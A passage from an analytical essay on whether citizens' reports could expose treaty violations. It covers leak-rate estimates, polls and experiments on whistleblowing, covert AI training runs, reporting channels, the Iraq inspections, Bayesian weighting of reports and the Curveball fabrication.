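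### Estimating the rate from real leaks

The best-known attempt to replace the assumed leak rate with a measured one comes from outside arms control. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come to light long ago. He used three American scandals that insiders had exposed to estimate the chance that any one person would leak in a given year.

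The scandals were PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods. For each one, Grimes assumed that exposure had become at least 50% likely by the time the secret came out, and solved for the rate.

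| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 (all NSA staff) | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 (present-day officers of the whole Public Health Service) | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 (present-day forensic staff) | 6 | 245 in a million |

The highest estimate is about sixty times the lowest, and the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 lies between them. At the PRISM rate, Melman's workforce of 20,000 to 40,000 would have only a 15% to 28% chance of producing a report within two years, while at the FBI rate a report would be almost certain.

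Grimes used the lowest rate for his main results, to favour the conspirators. He calculated that a ten-year conspiracy could include at most 1,257 people if the risk of exposure was to stay below 5%. He concluded that conspiracies of a thousand or more soon become untenable. But a weapons programme may need secrecy for a much shorter time. At the same rate, a two-year programme could include about 6,300 people before the risk reached 5%.

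#### The errors in the mathematics

Grimes's original equation was wrong for groups that change in size. In one of his examples, 5,000 conspirators gradually died off, and the probability that the secret had already leaked rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. This probability cannot fall, because a leaked secret cannot become secret again. Readers objected in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), and *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) called the research flawed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time. He said that his conclusions stood because they concerned groups of constant size.

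Grimes's corrected equation still treats the probability of at least one leak in a year, $1-(1-p)^N$ for a group of $N$ people, as if it were the average number of leaks in a year. Because a probability cannot exceed one, the model never allows an average of more than one leak a year, so it needs at least three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure even if everyone in the world knows the secret. For his moon-landing example, with 411,000 people, he gets 3.68 years, whereas the formula $1-e^{-nrT}$ gives about 1.8. The difference is slight when leaks are rare, so it barely affects the three estimated rates.

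#### The data

A more serious problem with the data, which Hagen (2022) raises in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, is that Grimes studied only conspiracies that had been exposed. Nobody can count the ones that remain secret. If nine programmes of the same size and length as PRISM had stayed hidden for every one that leaked, the true leak rate would be about a tenth of the estimate. Grimes acknowledged that his sample might exaggerate the rate but thought his generous headcounts more than offset this.

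The other main criticism concerns those headcounts. Most NSA employees presumably knew nothing of PRISM, as Grimes admitted. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that Grimes also counts every employee of an organisation as a conspirator when he applies the model. Only 28 FBI agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the forensic scandal, and counting them alone would raise the estimate from that case about eighteenfold. Some of Grimes's other choices matter as much. For example, starting the clock in 1932, when the laboratory opened, instead of in 1992, when an insider began complaining to his superiors, would cut the original estimate to less than a tenth.

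Hagen also answers a criticism by the philosopher M Dentith, that none of the three whistleblowers belonged to the conspiracy he exposed. Snowden discovered the surveillance, Frederic Whitehurst found other people's misconduct in the FBI laboratory, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their results in medical journals. Hagen replies that all three men nevertheless worked for the institutions involved, and that such people are better placed than outsiders to discover a conspiracy.

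This objection is partly good news for arms control, because it means that nearby colleagues, as well as a secret programme's own staff, might expose it. It also suggests that Grimes measured something closer to a leak rate per employee of a large institution than a rate per person who knows the secret. Anyone who uses his figures should therefore multiply them by the whole workforce. Applying them only to the few who understand the project would count the effect of compartmentation twice.

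Even a sound estimate from these cases would be hard to apply to a treaty. All three leaks came from institutions of the United States, which has a free press, and none of the whistleblowers had a legal duty to report or an international body to protect him. A treaty that provided both might raise the rate of leaks, while a police state might lower it far below any in Grimes's table.

A better study would take every known secret programme of a given kind, including those revealed only when archives opened, and divide the number of leaks by the total person-years for which people knew the secret. Programmes without leaks would also be informative. If 10,000 people had all kept a secret for ten years, the true rate would probably be below 3 leaks per 100,000 person-years, because a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a leak. Until somebody collects such data, the rate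 is uncertain by a factor of at least sixty.

### Large arsenals and the last few weapons

The number of people who would know about a violation depends on how large it must be to matter, which depends on the treaty. Portnoy contrasts cheating on a limit of more than a thousand missiles, which many thousands of people would know about, with evading a total ban, which a small cabal might do with three or four warheads.

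If each member of a twenty-person cabal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it each year, the chance that at least one does so within two years is 0.4%. For that chance to reach 95%, each member's yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 13. The organisers would also have picked all twenty for their loyalty. Ross similarly concludes from the literature on conspiracy theories that we cannot rule out a small group that never needs new members by arguing that somebody would have talked.

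Abolition also demands more certainty, as Rotblat insisted, but this matters far less than the fall in the number of people a secret programme needs, from thousands to twenty. Raising the required chance of a report from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of informed people needed, from about 11,500 to 23,000 over two years at the assumed rate.

Rotblat nevertheless expected citizens' reports to work better for nuclear weapons than for other weapons, because nuclear weapons require specialists and facilities. He did not estimate how many people a secret programme would need. His claim is convincing for a state that starts from nothing, since it must first produce the nuclear material. One of Melman's contributors put the cost of a plant to separate uranium-235 at about $1 billion, which implies a large workforce.

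A state that already has the material can skip that stage. Melman warned that if a country had produced warheads on a large scale, even a small percentage error in its accounts could leave dangerous quantities of material missing. A few officials could hold some back before the inspectors arrived. Rotblat's argument is much weaker here, and the countries with the largest arsenals are best able to cheat in this way.

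He also thought that people would do their utmost to prevent a nuclear war, which would make them more willing to report a nuclear weapon than any other weapon. That is plausible, but if the number of people who know falls from 20,000 to 20, each person must become a thousand times more likely to report to keep the overall chance of a report the same.

The length of time a secret must be kept supports Rotblat's case more strongly. A missile programme has to stay secret for only a couple of years, but a hidden stock of warheads has to stay secret for as long as the ban lasts, and the people guarding it eventually have to be replaced. Suppose that a hundred people look after the warheads, that a new hundred replace them every five years, and that those who leave remain as likely to report as before. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting in any year, the chance of at least one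 report is 14% after ten years and 65% after thirty. The state would therefore probably have had its secret weapons for well over a decade before anyone reported them.

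## Whether people would report their own government

A secret programme with thousands of workers risks exposure only if some of them are willing to speak. Leaks from American institutions give only a very rough idea of how often people speak out. Advocates of inspection by the people took a more direct approach, asking the public whether they would report their own government.

### The poll of March 1958

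William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, designed a poll for Melman's book. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its affiliates interviewed people in five countries between 7 and 13 March 1958, and the newspaper *Yomiuri* did the same in Japan later that month. Altogether they interviewed 3,629 people.

The interviewers asked whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would carry out regular inspections to make sure no nation made nuclear weapons or missiles. They also asked whether everyone should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them. Finally, they asked whether respondents would personally tell the organisation's local office if they learned that "someone" in the country was secretly making forbidden weapons.

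| | People interviewed | Favour the inspections | Favour a duty to report | Would report personally | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |

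Evan expected support to fall as the questions demanded more of people. It did in Britain, France, West Germany and India, but in the United States it rose with each question. At least one American in ten would therefore have sent reports to an organisation they had not said they wanted. The comments interviewers wrote down help to explain this. Americans who opposed the inspections often said the Russians could not be trusted, while those who would report violations said citizens should obey the law.

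Evan wanted to know whether people who said yes were putting mankind ahead of their country. He gave the same questions to New York members of two organisations with opposite reputations. The Federation of American Scientists had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons for more than ten years, and the American Legion, a veterans' association, stood for patriotism and military strength. Of 32 Federation members, 97% favoured the inspections and 84% would report a violation. Of 76 Legionnaires, 53% favoured the inspections and 59% would report a violation, which made them more willing to report than the British public. Evan concluded that many people may have been thinking of peace in general or of their legal duty, and not necessarily of loyalty to mankind.

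Scientists and engineers matter most because they are the most likely to recognise a forbidden weapon. The six samples included 51 of them, and 84% said they would report, compared with 69% of everyone else. Rotblat concluded from this that they were the key group for reporting by citizens. Chance alone would not easily produce a difference this large, but Evan combined the results from the six countries and did not give the nationalities of the 51. If most of them were American or Japanese, they were hardly more willing than their compatriots, at least 80% of whom also said they would report.

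Some of the samples were unrepresentative. Only 61 of the 250 Indians were women, because the interviewers chose people from electoral registers that listed few women. This probably raised the Indian figure, since 69% of the men but only 44% of the women said they would report. In Japan, 43% of the sample were college graduates, and more than half of the manual workers were fishermen, who had particular reason to worry about radioactive fallout. Rotblat later wrote that the samples matched the populations by sex and age and that men and women answered alike. This is roughly true of the American and British samples but not of the Indian one.

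The most consistent result, found in all six countries, was that people who worried more about nuclear war were also more willing to report violations.

### What the interviewers did not ask

Portnoy thought the questionnaire was poorly designed, because nobody can tell how many people took "someone" to include their own government. A respondent could have pictured a criminal gang or a foreign agent. The American comments about obeying the law fit that reading, since a person who reports a criminal has the government's support. When the government is breaking the treaty, respect for authority may discourage the same person from reporting it.

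The interviewers also did not mention that people who reported violations might go to prison, lose their jobs or anger their colleagues, so respondents did not have to weigh these risks. Only two of the six countries, the United States and Britain, had nuclear weapons in 1958. A Japanese respondent could promise to report a secret bomb without imagining the loss of a national arsenal. The American and British answers are therefore the most relevant to a disarmament treaty, and they are thirty percentage points apart.

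According to Portnoy's summary, Johan Galtung's 1964 survey in Norway found that an overwhelming percentage of people favoured inspection by the people and were willing to take part. This shows that the support found in 1958 was not short-lived, but the survey has the same weakness as the Japanese figure because Norway had no nuclear weapons either.

Evan was careful about what his poll could predict. People are more likely to act on opinions they hold strongly, and he doubted that many respondents had strong opinions about a law they had just heard of. But he also thought that a real treaty might increase support, because public opinion tends to move in favour of a law after it passes. He expected this only if the government was not trying to undermine the agreement, a condition that a government hiding weapons will probably fail.

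Neither survey covered the Soviet Union, the country that most worried Western critics. Portnoy saw no reason to assume that Soviet citizens would be less favourable than others. He cited Pool and Bowen, who argued that an autocracy might even produce more informants than a democracy. People under an oppressive government may well have more reasons to betray it, but they also have more to fear. Rotblat suggested repeating the poll in the former Soviet republics and in countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

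### What people say and what they do

Melman accepted that not everyone would act as they said they would, but argued that the inspectorate would still have massive support if even half of them did. An experiment in Amsterdam suggests that half may be far too high.

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, told 149 students about a study of sensory deprivation. A stern, formally dressed experimenter said that six people in Rome had been completely isolated, that all had panicked and some had hallucinated, and that he had refused to stop when two of them asked. He wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive. He asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, using words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the dangers.

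The experimenter then left the participant alone with a computer for seven minutes. The room had a mailbox and forms from a university research committee, which participants could use to report the study anonymously. The study was fictitious, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

Bocchiaro and his colleagues described the same situation to a separate group of 138 students and asked them what they would do.

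| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the message and report nothing | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse, but report nothing | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

The share who reported the study was about a seventh of the share who predicted they would. If Evan's figures shrank by the same proportion, the 80% of Americans willing to report would become about 12%, and the 50% of Britons about 7%.

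Reporting was easier in this experiment than it would be in a weapons factory. The form was anonymous and in the room, and the possible victims were the participants' own friends. In other ways, the experiment may understate how readily people would report a nuclear weapon. The danger was smaller, and the students had only a few minutes to decide, while an insider might have years. The experimenter had also told them that the committee was already considering the study, so some may have thought their reports were unnecessary. Because of these differences, the seven-to-one ratio is a reason to be wary of polls, but an inspectorate could not use it to forecast how many reports it would receive.

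Fourteen students reported the study, and nine of them had first written the message as instructed. An insider might likewise keep working in a secret factory while informing on it. Another 21 students refused to write the message but reported nothing. The experimenter noticed that these students often made up their minds in the first room and then lost interest in their surroundings, including the forms. In a weapons programme, people like them would resign or decline to join, and the inspectorate would hear nothing from them unless it sought them out.

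The researchers also gave the participants personality tests, and none of the results distinguished the whistleblowers from the others. A government may therefore be unable to use such tests to choose staff who will keep its secrets. But Bocchiaro and colleagues admit that, with only fourteen whistleblowers, the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

Workplace research also suggests that the people who say they would report wrongdoing are not always the ones who do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples totalling 18,781 people and found that the factors associated with intending to report differed from those associated with actually reporting. However, the samples came from studies with different designs, and for several factors the paper did not have data on both intention and behaviour.

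For *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia in 2017. Almost one in five had suspected a serious case of fraud or corruption at their current company, and he asked them whether they had reported it. In the same questionnaire, he asked the rest to imagine such a case. People who only imagined a case were more willing to report it than those who had faced one.

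Oelrich also measured how much people feared retaliation. He asked whether they expected trouble at work, and whether they doubted that anyone would investigate properly or that their identity would stay confidential. On a five-point scale of willingness to report, each extra point of fear lowered the score by 0.32 among people who had faced a real case and by 0.08 among those who had imagined one. He concluded that people underestimate how much fear will affect them.

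That conclusion depends partly on the scoring. People who had faced a real case scored five if they had reported it and one if they had not, while the others could choose any number from one to five. This alone can make fear appear to have a larger effect in real cases. When Oelrich compared the people who had faced real cases only with others who had answered one or five, the difference almost disappeared. The safer finding is that fear reduced reporting in real cases, and that people were more likely to report if their company had a code of conduct, training and a compliance officer, and punished misconduct. An inspectorate could offer its own versions of most of these measures. Neither seniority nor length of service made a significant difference.

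Melman's scheme could work even if far fewer people would report a violation than say they would. If 7% of 20,000 missile workers were willing to report, 1,400 people might expose the programme. The greater danger is that they would all decide against reporting for the same reason, and the events that lead a government to cheat on a treaty may well give them that reason.

### The evasion mentality

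Melman called the state of mind that makes a violation possible an "evasion mentality", and thought it had two parts. The organisers need an ideology that requires them to evade the treaty. This ideology usually grows out of mistrust and a conviction that the country is unsafe without the weapons. The organisers must also regard making and using very destructive weapons as natural, reasonable and even praiseworthy. Melman believed a violation becomes a serious danger when enough of the population shares this outlook. A handful of people might be able to operate a weapon, but they would need wider support to fight a war with it.

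His final defence against cheating was therefore a society in which most people found it unthinkable. He hoped to get there gradually, starting with a limited agreement such as a ban on nuclear tests. That would reduce tension between countries, leaving fewer people willing to help violate the next agreement. He also passed on a suggestion that an international agency should follow public debate in each country, so that a campaign to justify evasion would alert the inspectors.

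Some history supports his view that it matters how people see the treaty. Portnoy quotes R. D. Burns, who studied the arms agreements made between the two world wars and found that states violated the treaties others had imposed on them but mostly kept the ones they had negotiated. Germans under the Weimar Republic, many of whom regarded helping the Allied inspectors as betrayal, were living under an imposed treaty. A negotiated ban would start with more goodwill.

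But goodwill can disappear. Suppose a government signs a ban willingly, but ten years later it comes to believe a rival is cheating and starts a secret programme in response. The engineers it recruits hear the same news about the rival, and many will conclude that the programme is defensive. Melman's theory predicts that these engineers will stay silent. Inspection by the people would then be weakest during the kind of crisis in which a violation is most likely.

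### A loyalty to mankind

To prevent this, Rotblat wanted people to develop a loyalty to mankind in addition to their existing loyalties. He argued that when loyalties conflict, the one to the larger group takes precedence because that group can offer its members more security. He wrote that people would instantly forget their national differences if Martians attacked, and he saw no reason why a danger of their own making should unite them less.

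The comparison with Martians leaves out the main difficulty, which is that people usually imagine a nuclear attack as coming from a particular enemy, whereas an invasion from space would threaten every country. Fear of a nuclear attack may make one person want to abolish nuclear weapons and another want more of them. Evan found that worried people were more willing to report violations, but this does not show which response would prevail in a crisis. He expected the effect to hold only if fear did not lead people to seek safety in military strength.

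Rotblat's explanation of loyalty also weakens his argument. If people are loyal to the group that protects them, then in a crisis they will turn to their nation, which has an army, rather than to mankind, which has at most an inspectorate and a promise of sanctions. Rotblat partly recognised this, since he wanted the United Nations to have the means to enforce peace as well as keep it. Without those means, he was asking people to rely on protection that did not yet exist.

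The outbreak of war in 1914 tested whether the loyalty of Europe's socialist parties extended beyond their own countries. They had resolved at international congresses in 1907 and 1912 to oppose such a war. But most of the parties in the countries at war supported their own governments, each believing that its nation was under attack. A minority still opposed the war, and some of its members went to prison.

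Rotblat expected more of scientists, who share methods and colleagues across borders and, he thought, already felt part of a world community. His own career shows both the strength and the limits of that feeling. He left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, including many with strong international ties, and Rotblat did not expose the project when he left.

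So a wider loyalty will probably lead only a few people to report their government in a crisis. Those few could be enough to expose a programme with thousands of informed workers, but they are much less likely to expose one that employs twenty people whom the government chose for their patriotism.

Rotblat thought citizen's reporting could work even under a dictatorship, though he acknowledged the common view that it would not. He argued that a country like Saddam Hussein's Iraq, if it joined the treaty, would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. He also thought that every country had some scientists with a social conscience. An office would make reporting easier, but informants would still have to reach it without the police noticing.

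### Employees of AI companies

Some people who build AI systems have already criticised their employers in public. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, and to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

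An agreement that banned certain training runs would remove that last difficulty, since a covert run would be illegal, but people would still be afraid to report one. Five of the letter's thirteen signatories still worked at the companies, and four of them withheld their names even though the letter disclosed no technical secrets.

Signing a letter is also different from exposing a state secret. The signatories stated an opinion and asked for better rules. An informant would have to hand over facts, such as where the chips are and what they are computing, and could face prison as well as dismissal. People can wait to sign until enough colleagues agree to join them, but an informant usually acts alone. The letter was directed at companies, and an engineer who distrusts a company's management may still trust the government, or want it to stay ahead of a rival.

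Public letters may even help a government keep a secret, because the organisers of a covert training run could read the list of signatories and exclude them. A survey of the whole industry would then overstate the risk that someone working on the programme would report it.

The second part of Melman's evasion mentality is also easier to find in AI than in weapons work. He hoped people would come to see building a weapon of mass destruction as unnatural, but training a large model is an ordinary, well-paid job, and many who do it expect it to benefit the world. An engineer on a covert training run might be doing the same work as the year before, and only the agreement would make it wrong. Still, some AI researchers believe advanced AI could threaten human survival, and for them Rotblat's argument applies much as it does to nuclear weapons.

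An agreement between the United States and China would also depend on Chinese researchers. Several prominent ones, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have joined Western colleagues in statements about the dangers of advanced AI. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they called for international "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Some senior scientists in China are therefore concerned about AI and can say so openly, but we cannot infer from this whether a junior engineer would report a secret government project to foreigners.

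Oelrich's survey, which included 475 employees in China, offers some indirect evidence. He found broadly similar results in all three countries, although earlier research had suggested that people in Asian countries were less inclined to report wrongdoing. But he asked about fraud and corruption inside companies, which the Chinese government was campaigning against at the time. An employee who reported a bribe could therefore expect at least some officials to approve, but nobody who reported a state training run to an international inspectorate could count on that.

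A survey of AI workers would have to ask about a training run that the respondent's own government had ordered, and mention the likely penalty for reporting it. It would also have to protect people who answered honestly, especially in China. A list experiment can provide that protection. Researchers give half of the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four and a fifth, such as "I would report a secret government training run to an international inspectorate." If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% agree with the fifth. The researchers cannot tell how someone answered the fifth statement unless that person agrees with all five or none. The survey would still measure only what people say they would do, and the Amsterdam students show how far that can be from what people do.

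## How a report reaches the inspectorate and is checked

An engineer who decides to report a secret missile factory needs a way to reach the inspectorate that the government cannot block or watch. The inspectorate then has to find out whether the engineer is right.

### Ways to send a report

Melman suggested sending reports by ordinary post. The inspectorate would publish an address in the capital, and its staff would constantly mail test letters and packages there from all over the country. If any disappeared or showed signs of tampering, the inspectorate would know that somebody was interfering with its mail. Melman wanted to use the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives in designing the envelopes, presumably so that anyone who opened one would leave a trace.

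This test is cheap and quite sensitive. If a government removes 1% of the letters addressed to the inspectorate, the chance that 300 trial letters all arrive is $0.99^{300}$, about 5%. The ordinary post also loses letters, so the inspectorate would have to compare its losses with those at other addresses. It would also have to post trial letters near likely weapons sites, because a government could remove letters only in the town with the secret factory.

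But trial letters can only reveal that a government is stopping or opening the mail. If the police just record who posted a letter, it still arrives on time. In 1958, an unsigned letter from a street box gave away little more than a postmark and some handwriting. Today, the US Postal Service photographs the outside of the letters it processes, a camera may be pointed at the box, and the sender's phone may record the walk there.

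Bohn proposed telephone offices around the country that could take anonymous reports even if the police had tapped the lines, since the police might hear what a caller said without learning who was calling. Call records and voice-matching software have since removed much of that protection. Galtung's two-way household radio would have let people report from home. Every home would have had one, so owning it would not have looked suspicious, but the police could have located a set while it was transmitting. An encrypted messaging app hides the words, but the phone network may still record a connection to the inspectorate. Software such as Tor, which passes messages through a chain of computers, can hide the connection too, though using it attracts attention in some countries.

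Szilard's walk-in offices relied on asylum to protect informants once the government found out who had talked. The danger is in reaching the office, because police can watch the door and use face recognition to identify everyone who enters, including people who only wanted to ask a question.

The Soviet specialist Bowen, whom Portnoy cites, suggested that the inspectorate regularly interview leading scientists and engineers. This helps conceal who the informants are. If inspectors see 200 scientists for an hour each, the police know who attended but not who said anything useful, provided nobody has bugged the room. Interviews also reach people who would never come forward themselves, like the Amsterdam students who refused to take part in the experiment but did not report it.

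Portnoy thought every alternative to the post intruded on national sovereignty more than necessary. In 1971 that was a good reason to prefer letters, but the post now hides a sender's identity much less well.

A secure channel also doesn't protect reporters from surveillance at work. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for American intelligence, mailed a classified document to a news website. The letter arrived, but investigators found from computer logs that six people had printed the document, and that only Winner had been in email contact with the website from her work computer. An insider who writes from memory leaves fewer traces than one who prints a document, but gives the inspectorate less to check.

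### The Iraqi scientists

Inspectors in Iraq had an unusually strong right to interview people in private. USINFO (2002), an American government news service, reported that UN Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, let them hold interviews inside or outside the country without Iraqi officials present. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) was looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and the IAEA was looking for nuclear weapons.

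At first, nobody in Iraq would speak to the inspectors alone. By 28 January 2003, UNMOVIC had made 16 requests for private interviews to 13 people and held none, according to its joint statements with the IAEA (2003). A few days earlier, an IAEA team had flown to a plant in the north to interview someone who declined to speak in private, so the interview went ahead with an Iraqi official present.

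Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003) reported that the first private interview took place on 6 February, with a biological weapons scientist. On 7 March, UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that ten of the 38 people asked had accepted his terms, seven of them in the previous week, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) reported that the inspectors had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested by the time they left on 18 March.

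The IAEA interviewed 17 people. The interviewees at first insisted on having an Iraqi observer present. Later they agreed to come alone but asked for the interview to be taped, and only two spoke in private without a tape. A scientist could use the tape to prove to the security services that he had said nothing wrong. Once most people were asking for a tape, anyone who spoke without one looked suspicious.

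Interviews abroad were supposed to solve this problem. But TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* pointed out that the resolution did not explain how the inspectors would move families out or handle requests for asylum. Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but refused to grant asylum. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he would take scientists abroad only if Washington assured him that they could get asylum or return home safely. On 7 March, Blix said he intended to request such interviews soon. The IAEA settled the terms just before the inspections stopped, and apparently nobody was interviewed abroad.

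Asylum would not have protected relatives who stayed behind. The scientists also had the example of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who talked to inspectors in Jordan after defecting in 1995. He went home the following year, and gunmen killed him within days.

One incident came close to testing Szilard's open door. On 25 January 2003, a young man ran in front of the inspectors' vehicles in Baghdad shouting "Save me!", and they let him into one. He was carrying a notebook, which UN officials said was empty. The inspectors then handed him over to the Iraqi authorities, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Iraqi scientists refuse private U.N. interviews*. The staff had reason to be nervous, because about 45 minutes earlier a man with three knives had tried to get through the front gate of their compound. Still, anyone thinking of approaching the inspectors would have learned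 that reaching their car did not guarantee protection.

These interviews were harder than receiving a volunteer's report, because the inspectors asked for people by name, with the government's knowledge and a war approaching. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* also criticises the interviewing technique. Inspectors often asked vague questions in the hope of a revealing answer, interpreters struggled with technical language, and colleagues who compared notes afterwards found that they had understood the same interview differently.

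The scientists' refusals do not show that they were hiding weapons, because fear of the regime could make a scientist refuse whether or not there was anything to hide. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, said that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes, and American search teams later found no stockpiles either. Fear also made honest denials worthless as evidence. Iraq had named people who it said had helped to destroy its anthrax, and private testimony from them might have helped its case, but the inspectors left before interviewing them.

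### Portnoy's three steps

Portnoy borrowed a procedure for checking reports from the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time decided which complaints against governments should go further. By September 1970 the Commission had received more than 4,600 applications. It rejected about 4,400 without asking the accused government to comment and about 150 more after hearing the government's side. Many of the rest raised the same issue, so the Commission combined them. About 18 cases, or one for every 250 applications, went on to the European Court of Human Rights or the Committee of Ministers, a body representing the member governments.

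Portnoy's version for arms control also has three steps:

1. A rival state compares the report with its own satellite photographs and other intelligence, and drops it if there seems to be nothing in it.
2. If the concern is serious, the accused government sees the report and has a chance to explain. It can submit documents and, where necessary, admit inspectors.
3. If it cannot or will not show that it is innocent, or correct the violation, it faces sanctions.

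The Commission's record shows that an international body can discard most of what it receives without confronting a government each time. But its task was easier than an arms inspectorate's. Its applicants were complaining about their own treatment, so they usually knew the facts, and many applications failed on legal grounds, such as the applicant not having gone to a national court first. An arms inspectorate has to decide whether a factory exists from the report of someone who may have seen only one room of it, and it may have only weeks to act.

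Having a rival state screen reports first gives the inspectorate access to good intelligence that it might not otherwise get. The IAEA repeatedly asked governments for usable information on Iraq, and although it received more towards the end, the information remained limited. But the rival may want a crisis, or want to avoid one, and it could plant a false report and then "confirm" it. Portnoy acknowledged that a rival might demand an inspection that the accused state regarded as espionage. He therefore wanted citizens' reports to play only a supporting role until the two sides had learned to handle them together.

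UNMOVIC chose a more independent arrangement. Only the chairman and one office received the intelligence that governments supplied, and UNMOVIC sent nothing back. UNMOVIC thought this probably discouraged some governments from contributing, but the arrangement made it harder to accuse the inspectors of spying for anyone. A one-way flow is even more important for citizens' reports, because a leak could get the informant killed.

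The third step is flawed because it punishes a government for failing to prove its innocence, and as UNMOVIC observed, proving a negative is often impossible. Iraq, for example, secretly destroyed many of its weapons and records in 1991, and twelve years later it could not show convincingly that they were gone.

### How much one report proves

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before any report arrives, there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating. Suppose also that the inspectorate receives a report that passes its screening in 30% of cases where a state is cheating and in 3% of cases where it is not.

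Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 involve cheating and produce 15 credible reports. The other 950 are innocent and produce 28 or 29. So only about a third of the credible reports are true, even though a report is ten times as likely when a state is cheating. In symbols, using Bayes' rule, the chance of cheating $C$ given a report $R$ is

$$P(C \mid R) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.03 \times 0.95} \approx 0.34.$$

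That is enough to justify a visit but far too little for sanctions. About two visits in three would find nothing. Fruitless visits do little harm when inspections are routine, but the treaty may not survive many of them if every visit amounts to a public accusation.

The absence of a report proves even less. It lowers the estimated chance of cheating only from 5% to about 3.7%, because most cheating in this example goes unreported.

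A second report can greatly raise the estimated probability of cheating. The original odds are 1 to 19, and the first report multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 19. If the second report is just as good and independent of the first, it multiplies them by ten again, to 100 to 19, which is a probability of 84%.

Two reports are independent if, whether or not the state is cheating, the first makes the second no more or less likely. If both come from the same rumour, the second would have arrived anyway and adds nothing. Dependence can also be partial. If a false first report raises the chance of a second from 3% to 10% when the state is innocent, the second report multiplies the odds that the state is cheating by only three.

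| Evidence | Chance that the state is cheating |
|---|---|
| No information either way | 5% |
| One credible report | 34% |
| A second report that repeats the first | 34% |
| A second report that is partly independent | 61% |
| A second report that is fully independent | 84% |
| A third report that is fully independent | 98% |

Inspectors therefore need to know where each informant's information came from. Reports from two engineers who worked in different buildings are stronger evidence than reports from ten who all heard the same story in the canteen.

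Even honest eyewitnesses can share a mistake. *Technology and politics*, a chapter in the book *Verification: how much is enough?*, calls "yellow rain" a strong candidate for a violation that never happened. In the early 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxin weapons in South-East Asia and Afghanistan. Many refugees from Laos described yellow spots falling from the sky, and their accounts seemed to support one another. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later found that the spots they examined were bee droppings. The refugees had not copied each other's stories, but bees could have produced all the spots, so the matching accounts did not show that anyone had used a weapon.

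### Curveball

In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer later known by the code name Curveball, arrived in Germany and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had worked on trucks equipped to make biological weapons and had witnessed an accident that killed twelve people. The Germans passed his account to American military intelligence, which circulated about a hundred reports based on it.

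The Germans did not let the CIA question him until March 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq. Some officials who knew about the case doubted him, but on 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, still told the Security Council that an eyewitness had described the trucks and that three other sources supported the claim. One of the three was an Iraqi major whom American military intelligence had already identified as a fabricator, but nobody had attached that warning to his reports.

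UNMOVIC inspectors went to Janabi's alleged workplace three days after Powell's speech. According to a later *Los Angeles Times* investigation, they found a wall where he had said the trucks drove through, and their samples showed no trace of biological weapons. *Arms Control Today* lists no mobile weapons facilities among the inspectors' discoveries anywhere in Iraq. In 2011 Janabi admitted to the *Guardian* that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

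His lie supplied some of the most vivid evidence for the war, though it did not cause the war by itself. In the terms of the worked example, the Americans had counted the major's account as a second independent report when it added nothing. They also could not do the most basic check on a witness, which is to question him again and look for contradictions.

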